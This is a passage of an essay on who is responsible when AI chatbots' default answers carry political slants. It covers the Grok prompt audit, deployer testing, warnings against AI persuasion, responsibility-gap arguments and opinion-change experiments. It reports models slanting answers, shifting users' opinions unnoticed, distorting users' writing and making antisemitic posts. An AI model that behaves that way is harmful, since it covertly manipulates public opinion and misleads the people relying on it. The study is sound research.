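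Only the third guideline favoured a side. It reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang praising someone who states unpopular opinions without apology.) Adding this line to the other three produced more pro-life claims and fewer of the other two kinds. The line raised the support bias by 0.20, most of the 0.24. Without it, neither measure of bias was statistically significant.

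The line in Grok's prompt mentions neither abortion nor a side, and it ends with an instruction to be objective. Grok seems to have treated pro-life claims as the ones that challenge the mainstream. That association must have come from its training or its searches, since the prompt doesn't contain it, and another model might have responded to the same words quite differently. So the slant had at least two causes, but X had the sort of control that blame requires, because it could have removed nearly all of the slant by deleting one sentence.

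It is also fairly easy to show that xAI could have foreseen that telling Grok to defy conventional opinion might have political side effects. The company had deleted similar wording from Grok's instructions in July 2025, after Grok made antisemitic posts.

The audit covers one topic, and its posts were a decade old. It used only 78 posts, so the size of the bias is also uncertain. The audit measured Grok's claims, not people's opinions, though Tsirtsis and colleagues separately model how slants like this could spread through a social network.

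X is also an unusual deployer because it belongs to the same group as Grok's developer, xAI. The published prompt is in xAI's own online repository. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reports that xAI took its new name in July 2026, five months after merging with SpaceX, and Walla's *אילון מאסק מאחד כוחות* (2026) describes Grok and X as part of the same group after the merger. The audit is good evidence that whoever writes the instructions can create a slant, but weaker evidence for moving blame from developers to deployers, because X could have asked its colleagues at the developer to retrain the model.

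### When the slant comes with the model

Most deployers know and control much less. A company that builds a homework app on someone else's model usually can't see the training data or retrain the model, and it may not know that the model's answers favour strikers.

Another experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues shows that a well-meaning instruction may not help much. They asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, a task similar to a writing feature that LinkedIn offered for more than two years. The system prompt told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, which is roughly what a conscientious deployer would write. All the models still moved opinions in particular directions on at least some topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

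A deployer might be able to counter the slant through the system prompt. When the team added conservative viewpoints there, the models' lean in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. But the deployer would need to know how large the original slant was and choose a political viewpoint to add. A clumsy correction would replace the inherited slant with one the deployer chose. Switching to another company's model might not help much either, because the model families mostly leaned the same way.

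Deployers can still test their products, and a test need not be large. The whole "Explain this post" audit, including the four repeats, needed about 1,950 requests to Grok. But deployers have to test the feature itself, because in the editing experiment the opinions models gave when asked directly were only moderately correlated with the slant of their edits (r = 0.41). On atheism, the models' answers were favourable, but their edits made users' posts less favourable. A deployer that relied on a developer's test of the model's answers about politics could miss how the model changes users' posts.

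Deployers can also choose where and how to use AI. If a company that makes a homework app finds that every available model gives lopsided accounts of labour disputes, it can send students to an encyclopedia on that subject, or supply two historians' accounts and have the model work from both.

Disclosing the system prompt may be the most useful thing a deployer can do for outsiders. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the slant to one line only because X had published its prompt. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that companies generally keep system prompts private and that most platforms instruct their models to conceal them. *Position is Power* recommends that auditors examine system prompts along with models, which they can't easily do if the prompts are secret. X received criticism that a more secretive company would have escaped. Critics should treat a deployer that hides its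 prompt at least as severely as one that publishes a bad prompt, or they will reward secrecy.

How much testing a deployer should do depends on its size. Three people who run a homework app can't reasonably be expected to run a research programme, but they could try fifty typical questions and tell teachers which model they use. A deployer can fairly be blamed if it writes an instruction that slants the answers and never checks the results, but not if the slant came from the model and it couldn't reasonably have found it. Even then, it should explain why it chose that model and act once someone shows it the problem.

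### What users can be expected to do

Users make the final decision about whether to adopt a view they find in a default output. The argument for holding them responsible is that adults choose their sources, can ask for other views, and know from on-screen notices that the tool makes mistakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wants to give adults a lot of freedom and trust them to use the tool responsibly. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quotes this remark critically. Google has argued in court that users should double-check what its AI tells them.

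Holding people answerable for their beliefs respects their ability to weigh evidence and gives no company a reason to start managing public opinion, so the argument is more than an excuse for companies.

Users also influence what they read. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, point out that the wording of a question affects which evidence and perspectives appear in the answer. Someone who asks for evidence that a policy is necessary is asking for one side. Even a user who knows nothing about a subject can ask for the best competing arguments, the primary sources, and an account of where experts disagree. The student could have asked how the mayor's supporters saw the strike, and she would probably have got a decent answer.

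But nothing in the summary gave her a reason to ask. People who buy a socialist newspaper generally know its politics, but few know which way a chatbot's answers lean on Seattle's labour history. People who read AI summaries in search results haven't even chosen to consult a chatbot.

Germani and Spitale accept that no prompt can fully make up for one-sided training data. People who know little about AI or about finding information are the least able to tell whether their precautions worked, because they may not notice a missing source or a citation that doesn't support the claim. In such cases, Germani and Spitale would shift more of the burden to the system's design, so that users can see and check the evidence behind an answer. They think users share responsibility with developers, institutions and society, though not equally.

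### Whether warnings protect people

Users should answer for what they absorb only if they can protect themselves once they know about the risk. Several research teams have tested this by warning people before they use AI.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. Among those who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

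In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 argued with participants about housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, usually against the participant's existing view. Participants who received no warning moved about 8 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale.

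Warnings helped in both studies but failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in which people wrote about public issues with slanted autocomplete suggestions. The warnings were worded quite differently.

| Study | What the warning told people | Reduction in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, so treat it as a helpful tool | None detected |
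| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the party you oppose | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, plus Altman's links to that party and a photo of him with one of its leaders | 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives, someone can prompt it to persuade you, and it may stress one side | 46% |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | The writing assistant is biased | None detected |

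Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which way the AI would argue. Adding this detail made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. Across both versions, the warning cut persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%).

The warnings that worked gave people a reason to suspect the AI of taking a side or having a motive. That fits an older finding in psychology that people resist persuasion more when they recognise it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's mildest notice described the AI only as an imperfect tool, and their estimate is consistent with it reducing persuasion by at most about a sixth. Of the notices they tested, this one is most like those on real products, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

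Warnings may have failed with writing assistants partly because of their wording. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes an account that the researchers took inspiration from the messages in real AI applications. The activity may also matter. In a conversation, a warned person can argue back, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Autocomplete finishes the user's own sentence, so there is nobody to argue with. The slanted suggestions changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as ordinary text, which suggests that people partly persuaded themselves by writing them. Most participants didn't notice the bias. No study has varied the wording and the activity separately, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

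The strike summary falls somewhere between the two. The student reads someone else's text, so she could question it, but it doesn't look like an argument. An honest warning would also be harder to write. Orchinik and Rand could truthfully mention AI prompted to persuade, because they had done the prompting. Nobody prompted the AI to make the strike summary persuasive, so a truthful notice could mention selective emphasis but not a motive, and the motive may be what puts people on their guard.

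### Suspicion and good judgment

A warning can also make people resist claims they would do better to accept. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the AI argued for the expert consensus, so the warnings made it less effective at correcting a mistaken belief. Of the participants who saw no warning, 34% completely abandoned that belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

The researchers also told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Every fact they cited about Altman was true, and the warnings worked on both groups, with no significant difference between them. People were evidently reacting more to the AI's perceived political leaning than to the quality of its arguments. If every user learned this suspicion, default outputs would persuade fewer people, but each side might just believe whichever chatbot it thought leaned its way.

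Ideally, people would reject the bad advice and keep the good. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested something closer to this in a simulated medical task. Participants classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, helped by an AI that made systematic mistakes. Warnings made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but even warned participants made more errors than people who worked alone. They made these errors although the correct answer was visible in the picture, whereas a reader of the strike summary has no such evidence to check it against.

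Sometimes people notice a distortion and accept it anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI help. Among other distortions, the AI versions made the writers seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these changes but still preferred the AI text, even after the researchers made them aware of the distortions.

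This finding supports the case for user responsibility in one respect, because people who knowingly publish text that misstates their views can hardly claim ignorance. It also shows why user choice won't necessarily correct the problem. When Röttger and colleagues trained reward models to reduce the distortions people disliked, users became less willing to accept the text, so a company that followed its customers' preferences would keep the distortion.

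### Blaming users and letting others off

Maitra and colleagues argue that blaming individual users draws attention away from companies and governments, which have more power to fix the problem. They see this happening when a company designs an assistant that sounds confident, then adds a disclaimer in small type that leaves users to check its answers. They compare this with climate policy, where they think the focus on personal lifestyles has crowded out pressure for political change because public attention is limited.

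This argument concerns the effects of blaming users, so it could be correct even if some users deserved blame. The evidence for crowding out comes mainly from debates about climate change and may not apply to AI. But blaming individuals seems particularly inappropriate for opinion drift, because public opinion would have barely changed if the student had asked a second question.

Even very good warnings would leave much of the drift in place. Suppose a set of defaults would move everyone by 0.1 SD, or about 4 percentage points near an even split. If a warning halved that, as Orchinik and Rand's roughly did for deliberate persuasion, the public would still move by about 2 points. Users also depend on the deployer or developer to display the warning, and a company that relies on user responsibility has little excuse for choosing one that doesn't work. Fear of losing customers' trust may not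 be much of an excuse either, since Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibility. They agree, for example, that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing false information from AI, since checking sources is part of a lawyer's job. The same reasoning applies to people who pass AI answers on to others. If a history teacher copies the strike summary into a handout for thirty pupils, it is reasonable to expect her to have looked at a second source first, and to ask her why the handout starts with the shipyard workers' pay.

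## The case that no one is to blame, and the case for duties without blame

The teacher may have a good explanation for her handout, a careful deployer for its product, and a developer that missed the slant for its tests. If so, perhaps no one is to blame for the change in public opinion. One argument for this conclusion is that machines that learn are hard to predict. Another is that many people are involved and most of them contribute little.

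### Machines that nobody can predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) presents the first argument, beginning with ordinary machines. A manufacturer tells the buyer what a machine will do, and a buyer who uses it as described takes over control and responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted or prevented this. Since responsibility requires knowledge and control, Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. He also thinks society can't do without such machines,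 so it has to address this gap in responsibility.

A developer could make the same defence of the strike summary. Nobody at the company wrote it or knew that it would open with the shipyard workers' pay. The defence seems fair for a single answer, but opinion drift comes from the average lean of many answers, and averages are easier to predict. Matthias considers this in a footnote, where he writes that a maker may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but that this knowledge doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help decide who is responsible.

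He is right about the executive. But with opinion drift, people worry about the statistic. Suppose a model writes 55% of its strike summaries with an opening that favours the strikers. The developer can't know which version the student will get, but a random sample of 1,000 summaries would usually estimate that share to within about 3 points.

The lift is also a poor match for a chatbot because it learns while in use. The model behind a chatbot usually stays fixed between updates, so the developer has something stable to test. A chatbot with web search is more like the lift, because its answers can change overnight when the search results do.

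### Four gaps, and which of them fit

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of at least four responsibility gaps. People want a responsible party to do more than take the blame, and AI can get in the way of each thing they want.

| Gap | What is missing | Fit with opinion drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Partial: only if everyone took reasonable care |
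| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to each other | Good: no one can say why the summary opens as it does |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum, such as a parliament | Poor, unless a public body uses the chatbot |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Good: preventing drift may be nobody's job |

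Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the gap in moral accountability with a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because an AI system produced it. The teacher is in a similar position if a pupil asks why the handout starts where it does. The developer's staff may not know either, but they can explain how they chose the training data and what they tested, so the developer still has plenty to answer for despite this gap.

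Public accountability fits less well because it concerns officials, and most developers are private companies. But if a state school gives its pupils a chatbot, parents can ask the school to justify its choice, and the supplier might not tell the school enough to answer them.

The gap in active responsibility fits better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on people's political freedom isn't her job. They distinguish people like her, who don't recognise a duty, from people who recognise one but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The makers of a small homework app might be like the manager. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about their influence on public debate, so ignorance is unlikely to be the reason if they do too little about it.

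### Whether the gaps matter

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, the philosopher Peter Königs (2022) doubts that gaps in blame are much of a problem. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but she is still to blame because she was careless. So a gap can arise only when people took due care and meant no harm. Königs argues that such gaps don't encourage carelessness, since careless people would still deserve blame. He also suggests it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even if they were blameless.

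By this reasoning, a responsibility gap would do little damage, because it could protect only developers that had checked their models carefully. But the argument works only if people know what due care involves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem for a similar argument by the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that society accepts the occasional collapse of a bridge if its builders took all reasonable precautions. Engineers have standards for bridges, but there is no comparable standard for how many history questions a developer should test or how much lean in the answers is acceptable. Until there is one, almost any company can claim to have been careful, and the incentive that Königs relies on will be weak.

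Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They would rather ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. That question suits default outputs because it can be answered even when nobody is at fault.

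Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Sometimes every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when a hospital has too few ventilators for the patients who need them. Whoever chooses may suffer guilt and public anger, however well they choose. Danaher thinks a machine could sometimes make such a choice without suffering as a person would, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

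The strike summary has a little in common with these cases. If neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue, any opening will be unfair to someone. But writing the first sentence of a short summary causes historians little anguish, so giving the task to a machine spares people very little. Danaher also wants people to discuss openly whether to delegate a tragic choice, and to do so only when they are confident in the system, but nobody held such a discussion before chatbots began summarising history.

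Danaher accepts that companies could misuse his argument. He discusses an earlier criticism of Facebook, which blamed the complexity of its advertising system after the system helped advertisers reach antisemites. Facebook controlled that system and made money from the ads. A developer that called every slant an unavoidable dilemma would be making the same excuse.

For serious and unexpected harm, Danaher suggests social insurance funds that compensate victims without holding any individual liable. Compensation makes little sense for opinion drift, because no one could identify the victims or put a price on their loss. Developers could instead pay into a fund for independent tests of default outputs.

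A company might also volunteer to take responsibility where no one else has it. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI just by declaring it. A declaration can't make a company guilty of something it couldn't have known or controlled. It could still commit the company to explaining and repairing the problem, much as a host can promise to clean up after a party without having spilled anything.

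### Many hands

Large organisations made it hard to find anyone to blame long before machine learning did. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made it the first of four barriers to accountability for computers in 1996. She and her co-authors returned to them in the age of machine learning (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*). All four could protect the companies behind the strike summary:

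- **Many hands.** Historians, raters, the developer and the deployer all shaped it, and each can point to the others.
- **"Bugs".** The developer can call the slant an unavoidable flaw in a complex system. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible, because errors are part of how statistical models work.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People can say that the chatbot did it. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
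- **Ownership without liability.** A company can own and profit from a model while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for the answers.

Chatbots are especially easy to scapegoat because they sound like people. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that this invites users to treat a chatbot as a collaborator whose judgment they can defer to, even when they know it understands nothing. Sounding human also makes it easier to forget that a company chose how the chatbot would answer.

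Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks people give up too soon on holding individuals responsible. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is left to hold responsible. A deployer would be using this excuse if it defended a slanted model by saying that competing models lean the same way. The excuse has some force if every affordable model has the same slant, but the deployer could still have warned its users.

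Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but quite easy to find out who skipped the usual safety checks on the well. "Public opinion moved towards strikers" is similarly vague, while "the company released a model without testing its answers about labour disputes" describes something that particular people decided, or failed to decide.

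Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. An employee who skipped a test may deserve a reprimand, but it would be absurd to blame her for the views of a whole country. So the problem of many hands doesn't excuse everyone, but a large outcome can result from small faults alone.

### Contributions too small to notice

Suppose 50 million people read slanted summaries, and each becomes 0.1 percentage points likelier to back a new law on strikes. A reader who had a 50% chance of supporting it now has a 50.1% chance. No reader could notice that, but

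50,000,000 × 0.001 = 50,000 extra supporters.

If all 50,000 would otherwise have voted against the law in a referendum, the margin moves by 100,000 votes. That could decide a close vote and would hardly matter in a landslide. The change is also tiny in standard deviations, at about 0.0025 SD near an even split. (The numbers are invented, and real effects might be smaller still.)

The best-known puzzle about contributions like these comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have a victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but, as a New Statesman article explains,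 a prosecutor can no longer argue that each torturer made one victim's life perceptibly worse.

Parfit thought that these Harmless Torturers, as he called them, act very wrongly. One explanation he gave was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He later changed his mind about this explanation, writing in *What We Together Do*, a draft dated March 1988, that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together.

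Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the puzzle about two real disasters, the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed and injured many people and did slight, allegedly imperceptible harm to many more.

Opinion drift differs from both examples in a helpful way. Each torture victim ends up in terrible pain, whereas most readers of the strike summary vote as they would have anyway. The change appears only when someone counts the supporters, but 50,000 extra votes are perceptible even if nobody can say which voters changed their minds.

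### Two replies to "my part makes no difference"

The puzzle applies best to people who each contributed little, such as the raters. If 100,000 comparisons created the slant behind the 50,000 extra supporters, each comparison accounts for half a supporter on average. A rater could reasonably think that changing one answer would have made no difference.

Shelly Kagan replies to this kind of thought in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) by appealing to chance. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so only every 25th sale triggers another order. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens die. But a customer who doesn't know how many have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered. Similarly, one comparison might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of tipping the model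 towards the slanted opening. If tipping it would create 50,000 supporters, the expected effect is again half a supporter.

Kagan thinks the torturers' case works the same way. If no turn of the switch changed how a victim felt, the victim would feel the same after the thousandth turn as after the first. He concludes that some turns must make a noticeable difference, and that each torturer risks making one of them.

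Julia Nefsky isn't convinced that every such case has a tipping point. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. On her view, the act can help if, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way. Her account fits another of Parfit's examples, where many people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. One pint shared among so many quenches nobody's thirst, but it still helps if the men might otherwise go thirsty because too few people contributed.

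On Nefsky's account, a rater who judges a summary carefully can help to prevent a slant even if her choice alone doesn't change the result, provided that the slant might otherwise survive because too few raters were careful. On Kagan's account, she has a reason to be careful only if her choice has some chance of changing the result. The two accounts agree when the raters have no influence, for example because the developer has already fixed the opening, since extra care then can neither help nor change the result.

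Kagan's reply seems sufficient for votes and for many training decisions, because both involve thresholds. It also explains why the raters' duties are slight. An expected effect of half a supporter gives a rater some reason to be careful, but gives others little reason to blame a rater who was careless because they were tired.

### One decision that reaches 50 million people

If a developer's release decision exposes 50 million people to the slant, that one decision accounts for all 50,000 extra supporters. Unlike a rater, the developer can't say that its contribution was only one among many.

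Parfit considered a similar case, in which a lone torturer turns the switch once for each of a thousand victims who are already in pain from natural causes. No victim notices the extra turn, but Parfit was inclined to think the act wrong. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that it may sometimes be permissible to kill someone to stop them from inflicting a tiny harm on each of a great many people. That verdict doesn't carry over to history summaries, whose effects may not be harmful at all. But in both cases, a negligible effect on each person doesn't make the total negligible.

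The developer has a better reply if its users would otherwise have asked a competitor's model with the same slant, because its decision might then have added few or no supporters. This is a fair point about the developer's own effect, but Thompson's objection applies again if all the developers rely on it. The reply also fails for the first company to adopt a slant that the others copy, and for any company whose model is more slanted than the rest.

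The problem of many hands also arises inside the company, where dozens of people may have contributed to the release. That makes it harder to decide which of them to blame, but people can still hold the company responsible. As Thompson points out, they can condemn or fine an organisation without first proving that it is a moral agent.

Concentration makes accountability easier in one respect. Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable* compares ChatGPT with the many anonymous people whose posts drive others to extremes online. The public can identify and put pressure on one company much more easily than it could on ten thousand teachers who had each written their own slanted handout about Seattle.

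So a developer with a large audience can't claim that its contribution was too small, but it may still have the excuse that it could not reasonably have known about the slant, because a large effect satisfies only the control condition for blame. That excuse should get harder to accept as the audience grows, since testing a model costs roughly the same for a thousand users as for 50 million.

### Young's social connection model

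If a slant can remain despite reasonable care, with nobody to blame for it, someone still has to deal with it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a way to divide that work. Her main example is sweatshops. Someone who buys a cheap shirt didn't set the wages of the people who sewed it, and a small factory that raised them might lose its orders to a competitor. The workers can suffer even when the buyer and the factory are both following normal practice.

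Young contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility to the party whose wrongdoing caused the harm, which tends to absolve everyone else. Under her own social connection model, everyone who helps sustain the process behind an injustice shares responsibility. That responsibility mainly concerns what people do in the future, and it may include changing normal practice. Since nobody can change such a process alone, people carry out their responsibility by working together.

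Young keeps the liability model for cases where someone did wrong. For example, it suits the line in Grok's prompt that favoured pro-life claims, because one company wrote that line. The social connection model better suits a slant that came from old books, raters' preferences and ordinary training methods. But Young was writing about injustice, so someone who thinks the drift is harmless, or even good, has no reason to apply her model to it.

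Young proposes four measures of how much each party that shares responsibility should do. Power is the party's ability to change the process. Privilege is how much the party benefits from the process, since those who benefit are usually more able to help. Interest is how much the party, which may be a victim, stands to gain from a change. Collective ability is whether the party belongs to groups that can already act together. The measures apply to default outputs roughly as follows.

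| Party | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | High | High | Low | High, since there are few of them |
| Deployers | Medium | Medium | Low, except for schools and newsrooms | Medium, if they buy together |
| Users | Low | Low | High | Low alone, higher through unions and other groups |
| Publishers | Medium | Mixed, since some earn licence fees | High | Medium, through trade bodies |
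| States | High | Mixed, since some slants suit governments | Mixed | High |

### What each party would have to do

Developers have the most power and also benefit from the present arrangement, so they should do the most. They would have to test their models on subjects people ask about, publish the results, and correct any lean that is larger than necessary. Because there are few of them, they could also agree on a shared set of test questions, so that each couldn't choose only the tests that favor its own model.

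Deployers have less control than developers over the model, but more over the product built on it. They would have to test the features they build, publish their system prompts, and tell developers about any slants they find. A single school has little influence over a supplier, but a group of school districts could refuse to buy a model without seeing its test results.

The measures conflict for users, who have the most at stake and the least power. Young includes victims among those responsible because they understand their own situation and have the most reason to press for change, though this may sound like blaming them. Users could act together, which would be more useful than each of them double-checking every answer. For example, a history teachers' association could collect several chatbots' summaries of twenty strikes, publish a comparison, and ask the developers to explain the differences.

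Publishers affect default outputs through what they make available. For example, the BBC blocked OpenAI's crawler, which kept the BBC out of ChatGPT's answers in the think tank's test. A publisher may have good reasons to block a crawler, including wanting payment for its work, but it would still have to consider what the answers will rely on instead. Publishers that sell licences could ask developers to cite their sources clearly, so that readers can find the full account.

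States have the most power to make everyone else act. Because they could also use that power to bias chatbots in their own favour, their duties should concern procedure. A government could require developers to publish their tests and give independent researchers access to their models, and it could fund some of the research, without ruling on what the summaries say.

### Whether a shared duty gets done

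One objection to shared duties is that nobody will carry them out. Thompson worries that if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it". Developers could wait for a standard, deployers for the developers, and users for the government. Young's measures help by giving some parties more to do than others, but they don't set a deadline or determine who should act first.

Thompson proposes giving particular people the job of overseeing an organisation's structure and recommending or making changes to it. If they fail, everyone will know whom to blame. He wants these overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two can conflict, since people often learn how an organisation works by being close to it. The conflict would be especially strong for AI, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and could also employ or fund the overseers.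 An auditor with a legal right to see a company's tests, but no contract with the company, would avoid some of this conflict.

Thompson warns against leaving individuals out altogether. The 9/11 Commission chose not to assign individual blame. One of its leaders later said a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the politics but thinks the choice made the report less useful to future officials, who also need to know which decisions were mistakes. A review of a slanted model would have the same weakness if it recommended better testing without finding out who had decided to skip the tests.

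Duties assigned without blame can still lead to blame. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum argues against Young that someone who has a duty to act and lets time pass without doing so is at fault. This seems right for opinion drift too. A developer may be blameless for a slant it inherited from old books, but be to blame a year later if researchers showed it the slant and it did nothing.

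Cooper and colleagues argue that holding anyone accountable requires settling who must answer, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They note that the party who answers need not be at fault, and may simply be the one best able to explain. For default outputs, a named executive at each developer could answer to an independent auditor, before each release, for the lean of the model's answers on the thousand subjects people ask about most. If the Seattle strike were not among those subjects, the executive would bear little blame for the model's answers about it, but she would have to investigate them once the history teachers wrote to her.

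## How much default outputs change opinions in ordinary use

How responsible that executive is depends partly on whether slanted answers change readers' opinions. The ideal test would give thousands of ordinary users different defaults for months and then compare their opinions, but no one seems to have run it yet. Researchers have instead studied parts of the problem. Some used a model's real default answers but chose what people read. Others let people use a chatbot as they liked but instructed it to argue for a position.

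### An experiment with the Seattle strike

The experiment closest to the student's situation used the same strike. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read two short histories, one of the Seattle general strike and one of protests in 1968 by students who wanted university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Some people read text from Wikipedia, and the rest read summaries by GPT-4o.

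GPT-4o wrote three versions. For the default version, the researchers told it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it opinions from survey data to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

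| What people read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD more liberal |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.13 SD more conservative |

So the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. If everyone in an evenly split public moved by 0.14 SD, support would rise from 50% to about 55.6%, which is a lot for text that doesn't argue for anything.

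The estimate is imprecise, though. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 478 people, and the standard error of the difference is about √(2/478), or 0.065 SD. The 95% interval is then about 0.01 to 0.27 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

The default summaries had a positive effect overall but no detectable effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further statistical test gave moderate support for there being no effect in each group. The overall effect is a weighted average of the group effects, so it can't be positive if all three are zero. The most likely explanation is that the groups were too small. With a third of the sample, a real effect of 0.14 SD would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Still, the further test gives some reason to suspect that the overall figure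 is too high. The liberal summaries, by contrast, moved all three groups by similar amounts.

Shu and colleagues tested readers on only two events and one model, which newer models have since replaced. They also checked GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, which also tended to have a liberal framing. The framing persisted when they dropped the instruction to act as a historian. These results make it less likely that the two events were a fluke, but nobody measured how the other summaries affected readers.

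The experiment also leaves out most of what happens in ordinary use. Participants read what the researchers gave them, couldn't ask a follow-up question, and reported their opinions immediately afterwards. The researchers measured the effect relative to Wikipedia, and another baseline might have given a different result.

### Conversations without instructions to persuade

Other researchers have let people talk to models that had no instructions to take a side. *Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter, Lai and colleagues, did this before the 2024 US presidential election and was one of the first studies of how a model's own political leaning affects voters.

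A larger and more recent experiment covered 65 policy proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with the model, and the others talked to it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the participants who had them said the model had changed their views.

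On questions about US politics, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting movement in either direction. If half the participants had gone up by a point and the other half down by a point, the figure would be 1.0, but average opinion would not have changed. People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, which raises the figure. Average opinion therefore moved by at most 0.94 points, and probably by much less.

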